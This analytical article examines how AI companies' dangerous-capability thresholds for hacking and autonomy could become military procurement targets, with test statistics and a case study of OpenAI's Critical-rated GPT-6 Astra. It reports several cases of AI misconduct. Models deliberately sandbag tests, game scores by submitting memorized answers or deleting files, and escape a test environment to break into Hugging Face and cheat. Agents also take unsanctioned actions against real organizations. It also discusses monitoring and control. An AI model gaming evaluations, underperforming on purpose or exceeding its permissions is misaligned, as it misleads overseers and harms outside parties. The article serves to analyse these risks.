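# Dangerous-capability thresholds as procurement targets in military AI programs

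## Capability thresholds and procurement requirements

A dangerous-capability threshold is a level of ability at which an AI developer or a government must add safeguards to a model, restrict it or stop work on it. Leading AI companies have published such thresholds since 2023, for abilities that include breaking into computer networks, helping to make biological weapons and carrying out long tasks without supervision. Military buyers also set levels of ability in advance, but as minimums that a supplier's product must reach before they will accept it.

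Dangerous-capability thresholds and military procurement requirements had little to do with each other while armed forces bought aircraft and AI companies sold chatbots. They overlap when a defense ministry wants a model for its hacking skill or its ability to work autonomously, since safety evaluators test for the same capabilities. A threshold may then become a target, because the customer is paying for the capability it was meant to guard against. The evidence for this is mostly indirect. No known public document shows a military buyer copying a threshold word for word into a contract, so the argument relies heavily on inference from incentives, test methods and the history of particular models.

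### From a threat to a test

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal et al., 2025) describes how to design one for cybersecurity. Evaluators start from the decision that the test will inform, such as whether to release a model. They describe the threat (who might attack whom, and with what help from the model) and narrow it to concrete scenarios. From these they work out which ability would make the critical difference to an attacker, usually because it is a bottleneck, the hardest part of the job, or the part that lets an attack scale up. They wait until then to set the level at which that ability becomes dangerous and to build tasks around it.

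Gekker and colleagues work through an example in which an official must decide whether to allow the release of an AI system, and worries that it could help software developers with no security training to attack critical infrastructure. The official limits the question to attacks in the coming year, in one jurisdiction, by insiders whom the infrastructure operators already employ. These limits shorten the list of abilities worth testing. An insider can already program and knows the site, so general coding help and skill at scouting a target from outside matter little. The insider lacks the skill to move from one machine to more important ones within a network, which specialists call lateral movement, while keeping the ability to run malicious code. One possible threshold is therefore that a model can produce code that does this from inside the network and that standard security products would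 very probably miss.

On this account, a good threshold is reasonably easy to measure and closely related to the threat, and experts agree on whether a model has passed it. They should resolve disagreements about the definition at the design stage, before anyone has a result to defend.

Testing whether a model has reached a capability threshold is harder than defining the threshold. To test whether a model can find new software flaws, for example, evaluators might give it a flawed program and ask for hidden text that can be reached only by exploiting the flaw. But the model may remember the answer if the flaw appeared in its training data, or look it up if it can search the internet. Cutting off internet access makes the test less realistic, because real attackers are online. Results also depend on elicitation, the effort that testers put into tools, prompts and extra training to bring out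 a model's full ability. A developer has a reason to put less effort into elicitation if a high score would require costly safeguards, while a supplier has a reason to put in more if a sale depends on a high score.

Crossing a capability threshold should trigger safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes such rules as "if-then commitments", and they are a key part of companies' published safety frameworks. Typical safeguards are refusing harmful requests, monitoring users, limiting access, and protecting the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft. Under these frameworks, companies commonly test a model before applying safeguards, then analyze the risk that remains with the safeguards in place.

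AI companies' commitments to act when a model reaches a capability threshold are often loosely worded. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. A company that matched the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. Most companies qualified major steps, such as pausing development, with phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate", and it was often unclear who had the final say. Some had weakened their commitments in later versions without a clear justification. The scores cover only written promises, so a company may behave better or worse than its document. Still, a military customer affected by one of these thresholds is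 usually subject to a rule that the seller wrote, interprets and can revise.

Evaluation independence is important here, meaning the evaluator's freedom from those who gain from a particular result. It depends on who appoints the evaluator, who controls the budget, how much model access the evaluator gets and who decides on publication. Stelling and colleagues found little such independence inside the twelve companies they assessed. Seven scored zero on the involvement of internal auditors.

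### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

The lateral-movement level is a capability threshold because it describes what a model can do, without specifying a probability or a number of victims. A risk threshold is the amount of expected harm that a decision-maker will accept, so it needs both a likelihood and a severity. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, give an example from American aviation, where the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. For AI, they suggest that a company might limit how many percentage points a model may add to the likelihood of cybercriminals causing a given amount of economic damage.

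Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds, but they do not think anyone can yet estimate AI risks well enough to rely on them. They therefore recommend that a company first decide how much risk is acceptable, then trace the paths from capabilities to harm to find the capability at which risk would exceed that amount, and from then on mainly test for that capability. In 2024 they saw little sign that companies had taken the first step. Companies asked whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm, but mostly did not consider how likely that was. Later scoring by Stelling and colleagues supports this, as none of the twelve companies reached 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. In its 2023 framework, OpenAI also added to the confusion by using the name "risk thresholds" for what were really capability thresholds.

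The difference between capability and risk matters a great deal when the customer is an army. How much harm a capability does depends on who holds it, how many hostile people want it and how well society has prepared. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) likewise treats capability as an imperfect proxy for risk. Supplying a hacking model to only one military unit does not change what the model can do. Compared with a public release, it may well lower the risk of criminal misuse, but it may raise other risks, such as theft by a foreign intelligence service or an operation that gets out of control. Whether the sale of a model above a capability threshold is a lapse therefore depends on which safeguards the threshold required and whether they remained in place after the sale.

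If a danger level ever becomes a procurement specification, it will be a capability threshold, because a buyer can order an ability, such as getting through a defended network unseen, but no buyer orders a quantity of expected harm to the public. Companies have built their frameworks mainly on capability thresholds.

### How an American military buyer states what it wants

American acquisition documents also use the word "threshold", but to mean the lowest performance the buyer will accept. Calling this a "minimum requirement" helps avoid confusion with a danger threshold, because a supplier has to reach the minimum, whereas a model that passes a danger threshold is cause for alarm.

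The Pentagon has long set its most important requirements for major weapons as key performance parameters, or KPPs. These are attributes so central that a program that misses one counts as a failure, and the largest programs have between three and eight. According to AcqNotes' *Key Performance Parameter*, a reference page on defense acquisition, they must be measurable and testable. Each has a minimum, the lowest value acceptable given cost, schedule and technology, and an objective, the value the buyer hopes for. The Department of Defense defined the objective in an official glossary as the goal "beyond which any gain in utility does not warrant additional expenditure".

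*Requirements Rationale Guidance 3.0*, from DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, gives a sample requirement with both a threshold and an objective. An attack aircraft called Dakota must keep a two-way data link with a drone at a distance of at least 50 km, with an objective of 100 km. A buyer uses an acceptance test to decide whether a product meets its requirements. A simple one here might be to fly the two aircraft 50 km apart and see whether the video arrives. The buyer could refuse the aircraft if the link dropped out at 40 km, but the supplier would get no extra credit for a link that reached 150 km instead of 100. The military's broader term for checking that a system works as specified and suits its purpose is test, evaluation, verification and validation, or TEVV.

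The process that produced KPPs has since gone. It was the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System (JCIDS), under which a council of senior officers reviewed and validated what the separate services wanted to buy. As Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Hegseth Cuts JCIDS in Move to Speed Weapons Development* reported, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered its end in a memo of 20 August 2025, and so returned the setting of requirements to the services after 22 years. A copy of the order, the Office of the Secretary of War's *Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities* (2025), carries the later date of 7 November. ("Department of War" is the Pentagon's new name for itself.)

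Under the order, the council stops validating the services' own requirements, as far as the law allows, and ranks the military's most pressing operational problems each year. A new board matches money to the top problems, partly from a reserve that begins with the 2027 budget. A new engineering office runs experiments with industry to look for solutions. The services must review their procedures, remove reviews and certifications that add little, and give acquisition staff more freedom to trade performance for speed or lower cost. Feinberg's closing test for every organization in the department is whether it is speeding up the delivery of capabilities.

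The successor, the Joint Force Requirements Process, took effect on 15 January 2026. According to MHSRS's briefing slides, *The Joint Force Requirements Process (JFRP)*, the services choose their own document formats and handle their own certifications. A regional or functional command can now state a need directly, as a task, conditions and a standard, without a service sponsor. For urgent needs in an ongoing conflict, officials have 15 days to validate the request and a year to field a first version, and they accept compromises in training and upkeep for speed.

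The order did away with the common rulebook, so the form of a requirement for an AI model now depends much more on which office is buying. It did not abolish the KPP by name, and a service may still write minimum and objective values. The task-conditions-standard format would suit a hacking model rather well. The task might be to move through a network, the conditions a given set of defenses, and the standard to avoid detection by the defenders. Such a requirement would be close to the danger threshold that Gekker and colleagues derived for their worried official, except that it lacks a threat model.

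### The two documents compared

| | Capability threshold in a safety framework | Minimum requirement in a military purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes it | Usually the developer, sometimes a government | The service or command that wants the product |
| What a high score triggers | Safeguards, restricted access or a halt | Acceptance and payment |
| Who is rewarded for a high score | Nobody under the framework, which adds cost and delay | The supplier, and the office that chose the supplier |
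| Who may see the result | The developer and its chosen evaluators, and the public if the developer publishes | The buyer and the supplier, and others only if secrecy rules allow |

The left-hand column simplifies actual practice. A model that scores high on hacking also appeals to commercial security firms, so developers had reasons to welcome such scores before any military asked for them. Secrecy also extends beyond procurement. Under Executive Order 14409, issued in 2026, the US government applies the label "covered frontier model" to a model whose cyber ability passes a classified threshold.

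In a superiority-driven program, whose stated purpose is to be militarily ahead of rivals, more capability counts as success, so the reward for a high score has no natural limit. The Dakota's buyer stops paying for range at 100 km, but a buyer who must stay ahead of another country's hackers will want more capability whenever that country improves. A proposed American program to build artificial general intelligence (AI that could do most intellectual work as well as people) would be superiority-driven, while an office's purchase of a chatbot to draft memos would not.

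### Two meanings of autonomy

Safety evaluators test for autonomy and armed forces want it, but the word has two meanings. Operational autonomy is a model's ability to pursue a long task without human help. Weapon autonomy is a system's ability to select and attack targets without further human action. A munition that circles over an area, identifies a radar by its signal and dives on it has weapon autonomy, though its software may be simple and could not plan anything else. A software agent that works through a foreign network overnight, choosing each step based on what it has found, has operational autonomy but may never control a weapon.

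The autonomy thresholds in AI companies' frameworks concern operational autonomy. Raman and colleagues list "model autonomy" among their categories of intolerable risk and describe it as the loss of human oversight. They note that the categories overlap, since an attacker could use a highly autonomous model to help with a cyber attack. Public debate about military AI tends to concern weapon autonomy and whether a person must approve each strike. A rule on strike approval would not cover the agent in the foreign network, because there is no strike to approve.

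## Why a danger line can turn into a specification

The argument that military buyers can turn a capability threshold into a target has five steps:

1. The ability that a safety evaluation tests for is one that gives a military advantage.
2. The evaluation already exists, so it is the easiest way for a buyer to measure that ability.
3. Money and promotions go to the people whose model scores highest.
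4. Safeguards that lower the score start to look like defects, and the buyer wants them removed.
5. The evaluators come to serve the customer, and certify performance where they once gave warnings.

Incentives alone make it likely that suppliers will try to achieve a score that earns them money. The other claims need evidence about particular documents, purchases and institutions.

The overlap between dangerous and militarily useful abilities is partial but easy to document. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) lists the cyber thresholds that members of this industry body, including Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic, had in January 2026. One of Meta's covers a model that can break into a well-protected corporate network from start to finish without help. Anthropic's covers extensive network intrusions that are hard to detect. A military hacking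 unit would want both abilities. It would have little use for large-scale fraud, which another Meta threshold covers, and it already employs experts, so help for novices matters less to it. The argument is therefore most plausible for thresholds on autonomous attacks.

Some newer tests measure military skills directly. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) describes a test in which a model writes guidance software for a simulated drone. The drone starts 300 to 450 meters from a vehicle and has to hit it using a low-resolution camera, motion sensors and a barometer. The model gets twelve launches and can study the flight data and rewrite its code after each one. Its score is the share of launches that hit. Claude Opus 5 did best, scoring 80% against a parked, brightly colored vehicle, 47% against one moving at road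 speed, and 20% across all nine settings, including some in which every model failed. Anthropic built the test to track misuse and to show why it needs filters that block weapons work, and the paper names no military buyer. But a drone program could use a strike rate against a specified target as a requirement with very little rewording.

A buyer might use a safety evaluator's test because good tests are expensive to build. For example, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones", with about 20 machines and a 32-step attack that it estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. An office that wanted to compare hacking models could save a lot of work by borrowing or copying this network. But the office might find it too artificial. Anthropic says of its own drone tests that nothing substitutes for trying the hardware.

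A test could also enter a contract for safety reasons. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, Carter Musheno recommends that agencies buying advanced models require repeated evaluations, incident reports and audit logs. This seems sensible, but it would give a dangerous-capability score to the officials who decide whether the product is good enough.

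Once payment depends on an acceptance test, funding depends on the score almost by definition. It is less clear that careers do too. An office may promote people for delivering on time, staying within budget or avoiding scandal, and there is little public evidence on how much model scores count.

Safeguards might look like defects to a buyer because a model that refuses an instruction during a hacking test fails that part of the test. Developers often test a model both with and without its safeguards, and a buyer who saw both results could tell how much the safeguards reduced its performance. Evaluators also disable safeguards themselves. According to Out-Law, a legal news service, AISI disabled some of the protections that Anthropic and OpenAI had built into their models in July 2026 to measure the models' full capabilities. But AISI was only testing the models, whereas a military buyer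 would go on to use them. Showing that buyers treat safeguards as defects would require a case in which a military customer asked for their removal and gave performance as the reason.

The claim about evaluators needs the most evidence. An evaluator whose budget comes from the buying office has an obvious reason to please it, but professional standards or a separate chain of command may prevent this. (Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West have made a related criticism of safety standards in military AI.)

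### Ten attempts at a simulated attack

A safety official and a buyer can draw different conclusions from the same test. In a hypothetical test, a model attempts a simulated network attack ten times. A safety framework treats a success rate of 50% as dangerous, and a purchase contract requires at least 50%. Both thresholds refer to the model's true success rate, which is the share of attempts that would succeed over a very large number of tries. Ten attempts estimate that rate only roughly.

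An exact 95% confidence interval shows how rough an estimate ten attempts give. It includes every true success rate that is reasonably compatible with the result, and excludes a rate if it would produce a score so low, or so high, less than 2.5% of the time. If the true rate is 50%, the attempts are like ten tosses of a fair coin, which can fall in 1,024 equally likely ways. Eleven of these (1.1%) have at most one head, so a model with one success is very probably below 50%. Fifty-six (5.5%) have at most two heads, so two successes are not rare enough to exclude a rate of 50%. By symmetry, nine successes put the model above 50%, but eight do not.

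In *Binomial Distribution*, a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, Collins (2010) tabulated the lower ends of such intervals to help statisticians advise clients on whether a system is reliable enough. Swapping successes and failures gives the upper ends.

| Successes in ten attempts | 95% interval for the true rate | A safety official who must rule out danger | A buyer who must be sure of the requirement |
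|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 30.8% | Below the threshold | Reject |
| 1 | 0.3% to 44.5% | Below the threshold | Reject |
| 2 | 2.5% to 55.6% | Treat as dangerous | Not good enough yet |
| 5 | 18.7% to 81.3% | Treat as dangerous | Not good enough yet |
| 8 | 44.4% to 97.5% | Treat as dangerous | Not good enough yet |
| 9 | 55.5% to 99.7% | Dangerous | Accept |
| 10 | 69.2% to 100% | Dangerous | Accept |

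If the model succeeds two to eight times, the official has to treat it as dangerous and the buyer has to send it back for improvement. Neither is mistaken, because the official assumes the model is dangerous, and the buyer assumes it is inadequate, until the test shows otherwise. (OpenAI has used similar "cannot rule out" reasoning about a cyber threshold of its own.) After six successes, for example, the developer would have to add safeguards to protect the public and also make the model better at hacking for the customer.

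Real results often fall in this range, although no 50% threshold applied to them. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts according to AISI. Park and Leemis give the exact interval for that score as 6.7% to 65.2%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then succeeded in 2 of 10, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* puts GPT-5.5 at 3 of 10 and reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second network, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10. Under a 50% threshold, an official would have had to treat all these results as dangerous, while a buyer who wanted to be sure of 50% would have rejected them all.

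More attempts would help, since with 100 the two would differ on the result only if it fell between 40 and 60 successes. But testing at that scale is expensive, because AISI allows up to 100 million tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes) on these networks. More attempts also wouldn't settle the underlying conflict. At 90 successes out of 100, everyone would agree about what the model could do, but the result would still be a reason for restriction under the framework and for payment under the contract.

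The number of trials needed also depends on where the threshold is set. For an insider attack on critical infrastructure, Gekker and colleagues suggest that a model might count as dangerous if its code spreads through a network and does damage 10% of the time. Ten failures in a row would not rule that out, since the true rate could still be as high as 30.8%. Ruling it out would take 36 failures in a row. But a buyer who requires a success rate of at least 10% could be confident that the model meets it after four successes in ten trials.

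Neither side has to demand 95% confidence. A hurried buyer might accept any model that succeeded in at least five of ten attempts, but that rule has a more than one-in-three chance of accepting a model whose true success rate is only 40%. The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent and that the simulated network fairly represents real ones. The second assumption becomes harder to defend once people start trying to raise the score.

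### Goodhart's law and the direction of distortion

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target. Charles Goodhart noticed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to break down when policymakers used them for control, and Marilyn Strathern later stated the general form. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) applies the law to AI benchmarks. A benchmark is useful only while its score tracks the ability it is meant to measure. If developers train on the test's questions, report results selectively or tune a model to please its graders, the score increasingly reflects those efforts instead.

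David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four ways in which this happens, which *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) lists as regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. All four could affect the purchase of a hacking model:

- **Regressional:** The buyer picks the top scorer, who is partly just lucky. If five models each have a true success rate of 50% and make ten attempts, there is a 61% chance that the best of them scores seven or more.
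- **Extremal:** The score tracks ability among ordinary models but not at the very top, where models may be exploiting quirks of the simulated network.
- **Causal:** The supplier improves something that goes along with the ability without producing it, such as familiarity with the test's software tools.
- **Adversarial:** The supplier games the test on purpose.

Whether a developer has reason to inflate or lower a model's score depends on what a high score brings. A developer that wants to avoid costly safeguards can lower the score, sometimes greatly, by giving the model fewer tools, less time or a mediocre prompt. In one set of cyber tests, AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task so that it can compare results over time, and it says that the limit understates what they can do. Without the limit, the newest models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate the measure. A developer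 could set a similar limit to avoid safeguards and still report the result truthfully.

A model might also deliberately do badly on a test to avoid restrictions that a high score would trigger. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (2026) calls this "capability sandbagging". One possible sign is correct reasoning followed by a wrong answer. The paper is about how models behave, but the thresholds it mentions give developers the same motive.

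A supplier that wants a sale gains from training its model to the test. Gekker and colleagues describe a hacking exercise in which a model had to extract a hidden piece of text from a file. Before opening anything, the model wrote out a command together with the file's supposed contents, including the correct answer, and submitted that answer successfully. The exercise had evidently been in its training data. In another case, a model that had to reproduce the contents of a file deleted the file and submitted nothing, which earned a nearly perfect score. A buyer who saw only the scores would have overrated both models.

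Training to the test can also produce real capability. A supplier that trains a model on a hundred different simulated networks may make it better at breaking into networks in general. An inflated score is mainly the buyer's problem, because soldiers would get a tool that fails them. A real improvement is what the buyer wanted, but it is also what the capability threshold was supposed to guard against. The safety worry about procurement therefore applies even if nobody cheats, and is if anything greater when the supplier is honest and competent.

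A developer that sells to both the public and the military has a motive to show low capability in its safety report and high capability in its sales demonstration. It could use modest elicitation for the first and the best available tools for the second, and get two different but accurate scores for the same model. A reader would need to know the token limit, the tools, the number of attempts and whether safeguards were on to interpret either score. The Frontier Model Forum says that developers have no common standard for elicitation in hacking exercises, which makes their results hard to compare even when nobody has a reason to skew them.

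People can also distort the test itself. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes two ways an AI agent can game an evaluation. It can shift its effort towards whatever the evaluation covers, which the paper names after Goodhart, or it can weaken the evaluation so that it covers less, which the paper names after Campbell. The evaluator can respond to the first by testing more things, but a more capable agent might undermine that remedy by weakening the evaluation. The paper presents this as a conjecture about AI agents, not an established result, so it is only an analogy for what happens in a ministry. But it fits the claim that evaluators come to serve the customer. A program office with a delivery date could drop an awkward scenario, replace a strict evaluator or classify a bad result, and the test would then miss more.

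### Authorized use and the risks it leaves

One objection to the argument is that armed forces are allowed to do what the thresholds are meant to prevent. Companies worry about hacking ability largely because criminals and terrorists might use it. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, sorts cyber attackers into six groups, including criminals, political activists and thrill seekers, and writes that only states can claim legitimate use of offensive cyber. The Frontier Model Forum finds that company frameworks mostly concern less skilled attackers and generally do not discuss thresholds for highly skilled, well-funded ones. If a threshold is about helping amateurs, a sale to professional military hackers does not breach its wording or, arguably, its purpose.

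The objection is mostly right about misuse, but there are exceptions. Microsoft's highest cyber threshold includes helping a well-resourced expert attack hardened targets, and a military hacking unit fits that description. Individuals may also abuse access that their employer is entitled to. Lohn notes that some criminal groups include moonlighting state hackers. Who counts as an authorized user also depends on which state decides. Anthropic's report on its drone tests repeats its chief executive's warning about a model trained in secret and given only to China's armed forces and security ministry. China's government would presumably regard them as authorized users.

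The objection is weaker for risks other than misuse. Theft is the clearest case, because the right to use a model does not prevent its theft. If the military version lacks the usual refusals, the stolen copy lacks them too. Musheno compares an attacker's existing expertise, money and equipment to the lower part of a ladder, to which a model can add rungs. A foreign intelligence service starts high up, so the stolen model might be all it needs to carry out an attack that a novice could not manage even with the model.

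Authorized users can have accidents too. AISI, a government body that tests dangerous models, had the right to run a routine cyber evaluation in July 2026. Its *Incident Report* describes how AI agents took sustained action against real people and organizations without permission during that evaluation. AISI had given the agents internet access and disabled some safety filters, and Out-Law reported that it had not explicitly told them what they were forbidden to do online. According to the technical report, quoted by Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, there were 19 unsanctioned actions across 122 attempts. None succeeded, and AISI knows of no resulting harm.

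Losing control of a model is a closely related possibility. Earlier in July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in one of its cyber evaluations had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Musheno's account, they used a previously unknown software flaw, moved from system to system and obtained information that helped them cheat on the evaluation. They therefore used the capability being tested to cheat on the test. In September, AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Such attacks reach a target through software it relies on.

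These incidents happened in laboratories and test centers, so they are only indirect evidence about military use. A military might contain its agents better, or it might connect them to more dangerous systems. Either way, the incidents suggest that a buyer's legal authority is a good answer only to concerns about who is using the model.

Refusals mainly prevent misuse, and a military customer may have a fair case for removing those that keep its staff from doing lawful work. Securing the model's weights guards against theft, while monitoring and containment limit accidents and loss of control. These safeguards are just as necessary when the customer is a government. A military contract that removed refusals but strengthened the other safeguards could make them better than a public chatbot's.

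### Control, better tests and commercial demand

Defenders of military programs point out that armed forces want systems they can control. An officer has no use for an agent that attacks the wrong network, and a commander answers for what subordinates do. This should make military buyers demand more reliability than the average company does, and may lead them to pay for safety work that helps everyone.

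But an obedient system can still be dangerous because, as Musheno notes, a model may do exactly what a malicious user wants. Operator control protects the operator, but it protects outsiders only to the extent that the operator means them no harm. A buyer who wants control would also have to write it into the requirement, for instance by failing any model that touches a machine outside the permitted list. If the contract counted only successful intrusions, a model that strayed outside the list on its way to the target would pass.

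Even a well-written rule of that kind is hard to test. By the same arithmetic as before, the true violation rate could be as high as 30.8% after ten attempts without a violation. Collins's figures imply that it could still be 3.6% after a hundred. At that rate, an agent that makes thousands of attempts in service would commit many unauthorized intrusions. It takes much less testing to show that a model can often do one thing than to show that it almost never does another, so a program short of time will tend to have better evidence of ability than of restraint.

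Procurement could improve the measurement of dangerous abilities. AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, which makes them easier than a well-guarded real network. A military that expects to face real defenders has good reason to add them. It also wants full elicitation, since it is paying for the model's full ability, and this would correct the bias towards low scores in safety reports. A careful buyer could also use known remedies for training to the test. Anthropic varied every launch in its drone tests, and in a related test of navigation without reliable GPS, it scored the final software on five flights that the model had not seen. Gekker and colleagues recommend new tasks and randomized details.

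This is probably the best reason to welcome military involvement in testing. How much a test improves safety depends on who learns the result and what they must do about it. If a secret test shows that a model can defeat a network's defenses, and the company never hears of it, the public version may keep safeguards designed for a weaker model. A buyer's test may also leave out information that a safety official needs. The buyer wants to know how trained staff perform with the model, while the official may be more interested in what a novice could do with it. Musheno suggests comparing what novices, experts, organizations and states can each accomplish with and without a model, which is more than any buyer needs to decide on a purchase.

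Finally, security firms also pay for dangerous abilities such as hacking, and the Frontier Model Forum expects developers to weigh the benefit to defenders when they set thresholds. In *Benchmarks of Progress vs Benchmarks of Peril*, a student project, Listwan (2025) observes that companies have strong incentives to optimize for benchmarks of commercially valuable skills such as programming. Since programming skill carries over to hacking, AI companies would have kept improving their models' hacking ability even without military demand.

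This objection refutes any claim that military demand is the sole or even the main cause, but military demand could still contribute. A security firm that wants to repair its own software can usually accept monitoring and limits on whom the model may attack, and it has little need for stealth. A military customer may want to attack other people's networks undetected, and it can ask for fewer refusals and keep the arrangement secret. The best test is therefore to compare a developer's military and commercial versions of the same model. If both have the same safeguards and are open to outside evaluators, there is little reason to blame the military buyer for the developer's pursuit of higher scores.

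## OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold and GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to the general public. It was the first model OpenAI had rated Critical, the highest cyber level in its safety framework, and OpenAI had written that threshold itself. The case is a baseline for the military ones because it shows what a developer does with a danger level when no military buyer is driving the decision.

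### What High and Critical require

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the second version of a document the company first published in December 2023. It concerns "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It sets two capability thresholds for cybersecurity. A model reaches the High threshold if it removes bottlenecks that limit the scale of cyber operations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in real operations.

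A model is Critical if, without human help, it can find zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's makers) of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and write working exploits for them. It also qualifies if, given only a broad goal, it can devise a new kind of attack on well-defended targets and carry it out from start to finish.

For a High model, the framework requires a listed set of security controls, safeguards against misuse before public release, and safeguards against misalignment (the model acting against its developer's or user's intentions) before large-scale use inside the company. For a Critical model, safeguards must be in place during development, even if the company never plans to release it. The framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. It describes the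 High standard in some detail but defers the Critical one. OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the document before any of its models reached the Critical threshold.

OpenAI may release a model at either level once its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, argues that this phrase is too vague to show how much assurance is enough. A Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but OpenAI's leadership appoints its members, makes the final decision and may act without the group. The board can reverse leadership's decision. Another clause lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparable model with weaker ones, as long as OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change and stays more protective than the rival. OpenAI's case for releasing Astra does not rely on this clause.

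### From High to Critical

OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reported that the company's models had improved their scores on hacking exercises from 27% in August to 76% in November, and that the company was planning as though each new model could reach High. In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model that it treated as High. GPT-5.4 followed on March 5 and was the first general-purpose model with safeguards for that level, according to AI Productivity's *GPT-5.4 System Card*. GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, was also High.

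OpenAI made its first announcement about Astra on August 7, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical capability. OpenAI had taken the same cautious approach before. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with Californian and European law, mentions treating models as over a threshold when the company could not show that they were under it. OpenAI tightened isolation, network access and protection of Astra's weights, began monitoring all of the model's work as an agent, and paused internal activities that did not yet meet the new controls.

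On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said that the company's largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) was on hold. OpenAI restarted a large run on August 28. On September 1, its *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra did meet the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release. Astra went on sale two days later, on September 3, which was 27 days after the first announcement.

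OpenAI did not halt all development of Astra, but continued smaller training runs and work that met the new controls. This may still satisfy the framework, because it requires a halt only until OpenAI has specified Critical safeguards, and the company listed new controls on the day it raised the alarm. However, its public documents describe those controls without setting out a Critical standard as detailed as the High one. On August 18, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was still rewriting the framework. The safety documents released with Astra apply the 2025 definition, so OpenAI appears to have reached Critical before making the update it had expected to make first.

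The threshold was also not the only cause of the delay. OpenAI says it paused some frontier training for two weeks because of the July break-in at Hugging Face, in which Astra was not involved. Other measures followed more directly from the Critical assessment. OpenAI applied its strictest security rules to Astra because of its possible cyber ability, and from August 7 it required monitoring whenever anyone ran Astra with tools. Across all its monitored work, OpenAI estimates that monitoring requires additional computing power equal to roughly 20% of the computing power being monitored.

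### The evidence for the Critical finding

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) combines automated tests, longer exercises under expert supervision and results from an outside company. One automated test, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model also gets the source code, the official fix and debugging tools, but no example of an attack. The test gives credit for each stage the model reaches, from triggering the faulty code to running arbitrary code, and pools the results of five attempts at each flaw.

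Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried. The company suspects that this score is too high because some of the flaws were in Astra's training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and broke in with a different one it had memorized. OpenAI therefore built a version with 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended, and Astra succeeded on these 31.5% of the time. The two scores are not directly comparable, because ExploitBench gives credit for partial progress, but the gap still suggests that the perfect score overstates Astra's ability. GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model that OpenAI released later in September, succeeded 5.5% of the time on the new version. Astra also found and used two zero-days during the testing.

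The other tests can be used to compare Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI ran the first four, and Irregular, a security company, ran the last two. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* is the source for Astra's ExploitGym score.

| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitGym | Turn 869 known flaws into working attacks | 30.3% | 42.4% |
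| SEC-bench Pro | Find flaws in two large JavaScript engines | 79.1% | 85.4% |
| SRE-Bench | Work out how programs function without their source code, in up to four tries | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| Sandbox Bench | Break software of the kinds that help to contain AI agents | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| FrontierCyber | Find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench | Carry out long attacks, solved at least once | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

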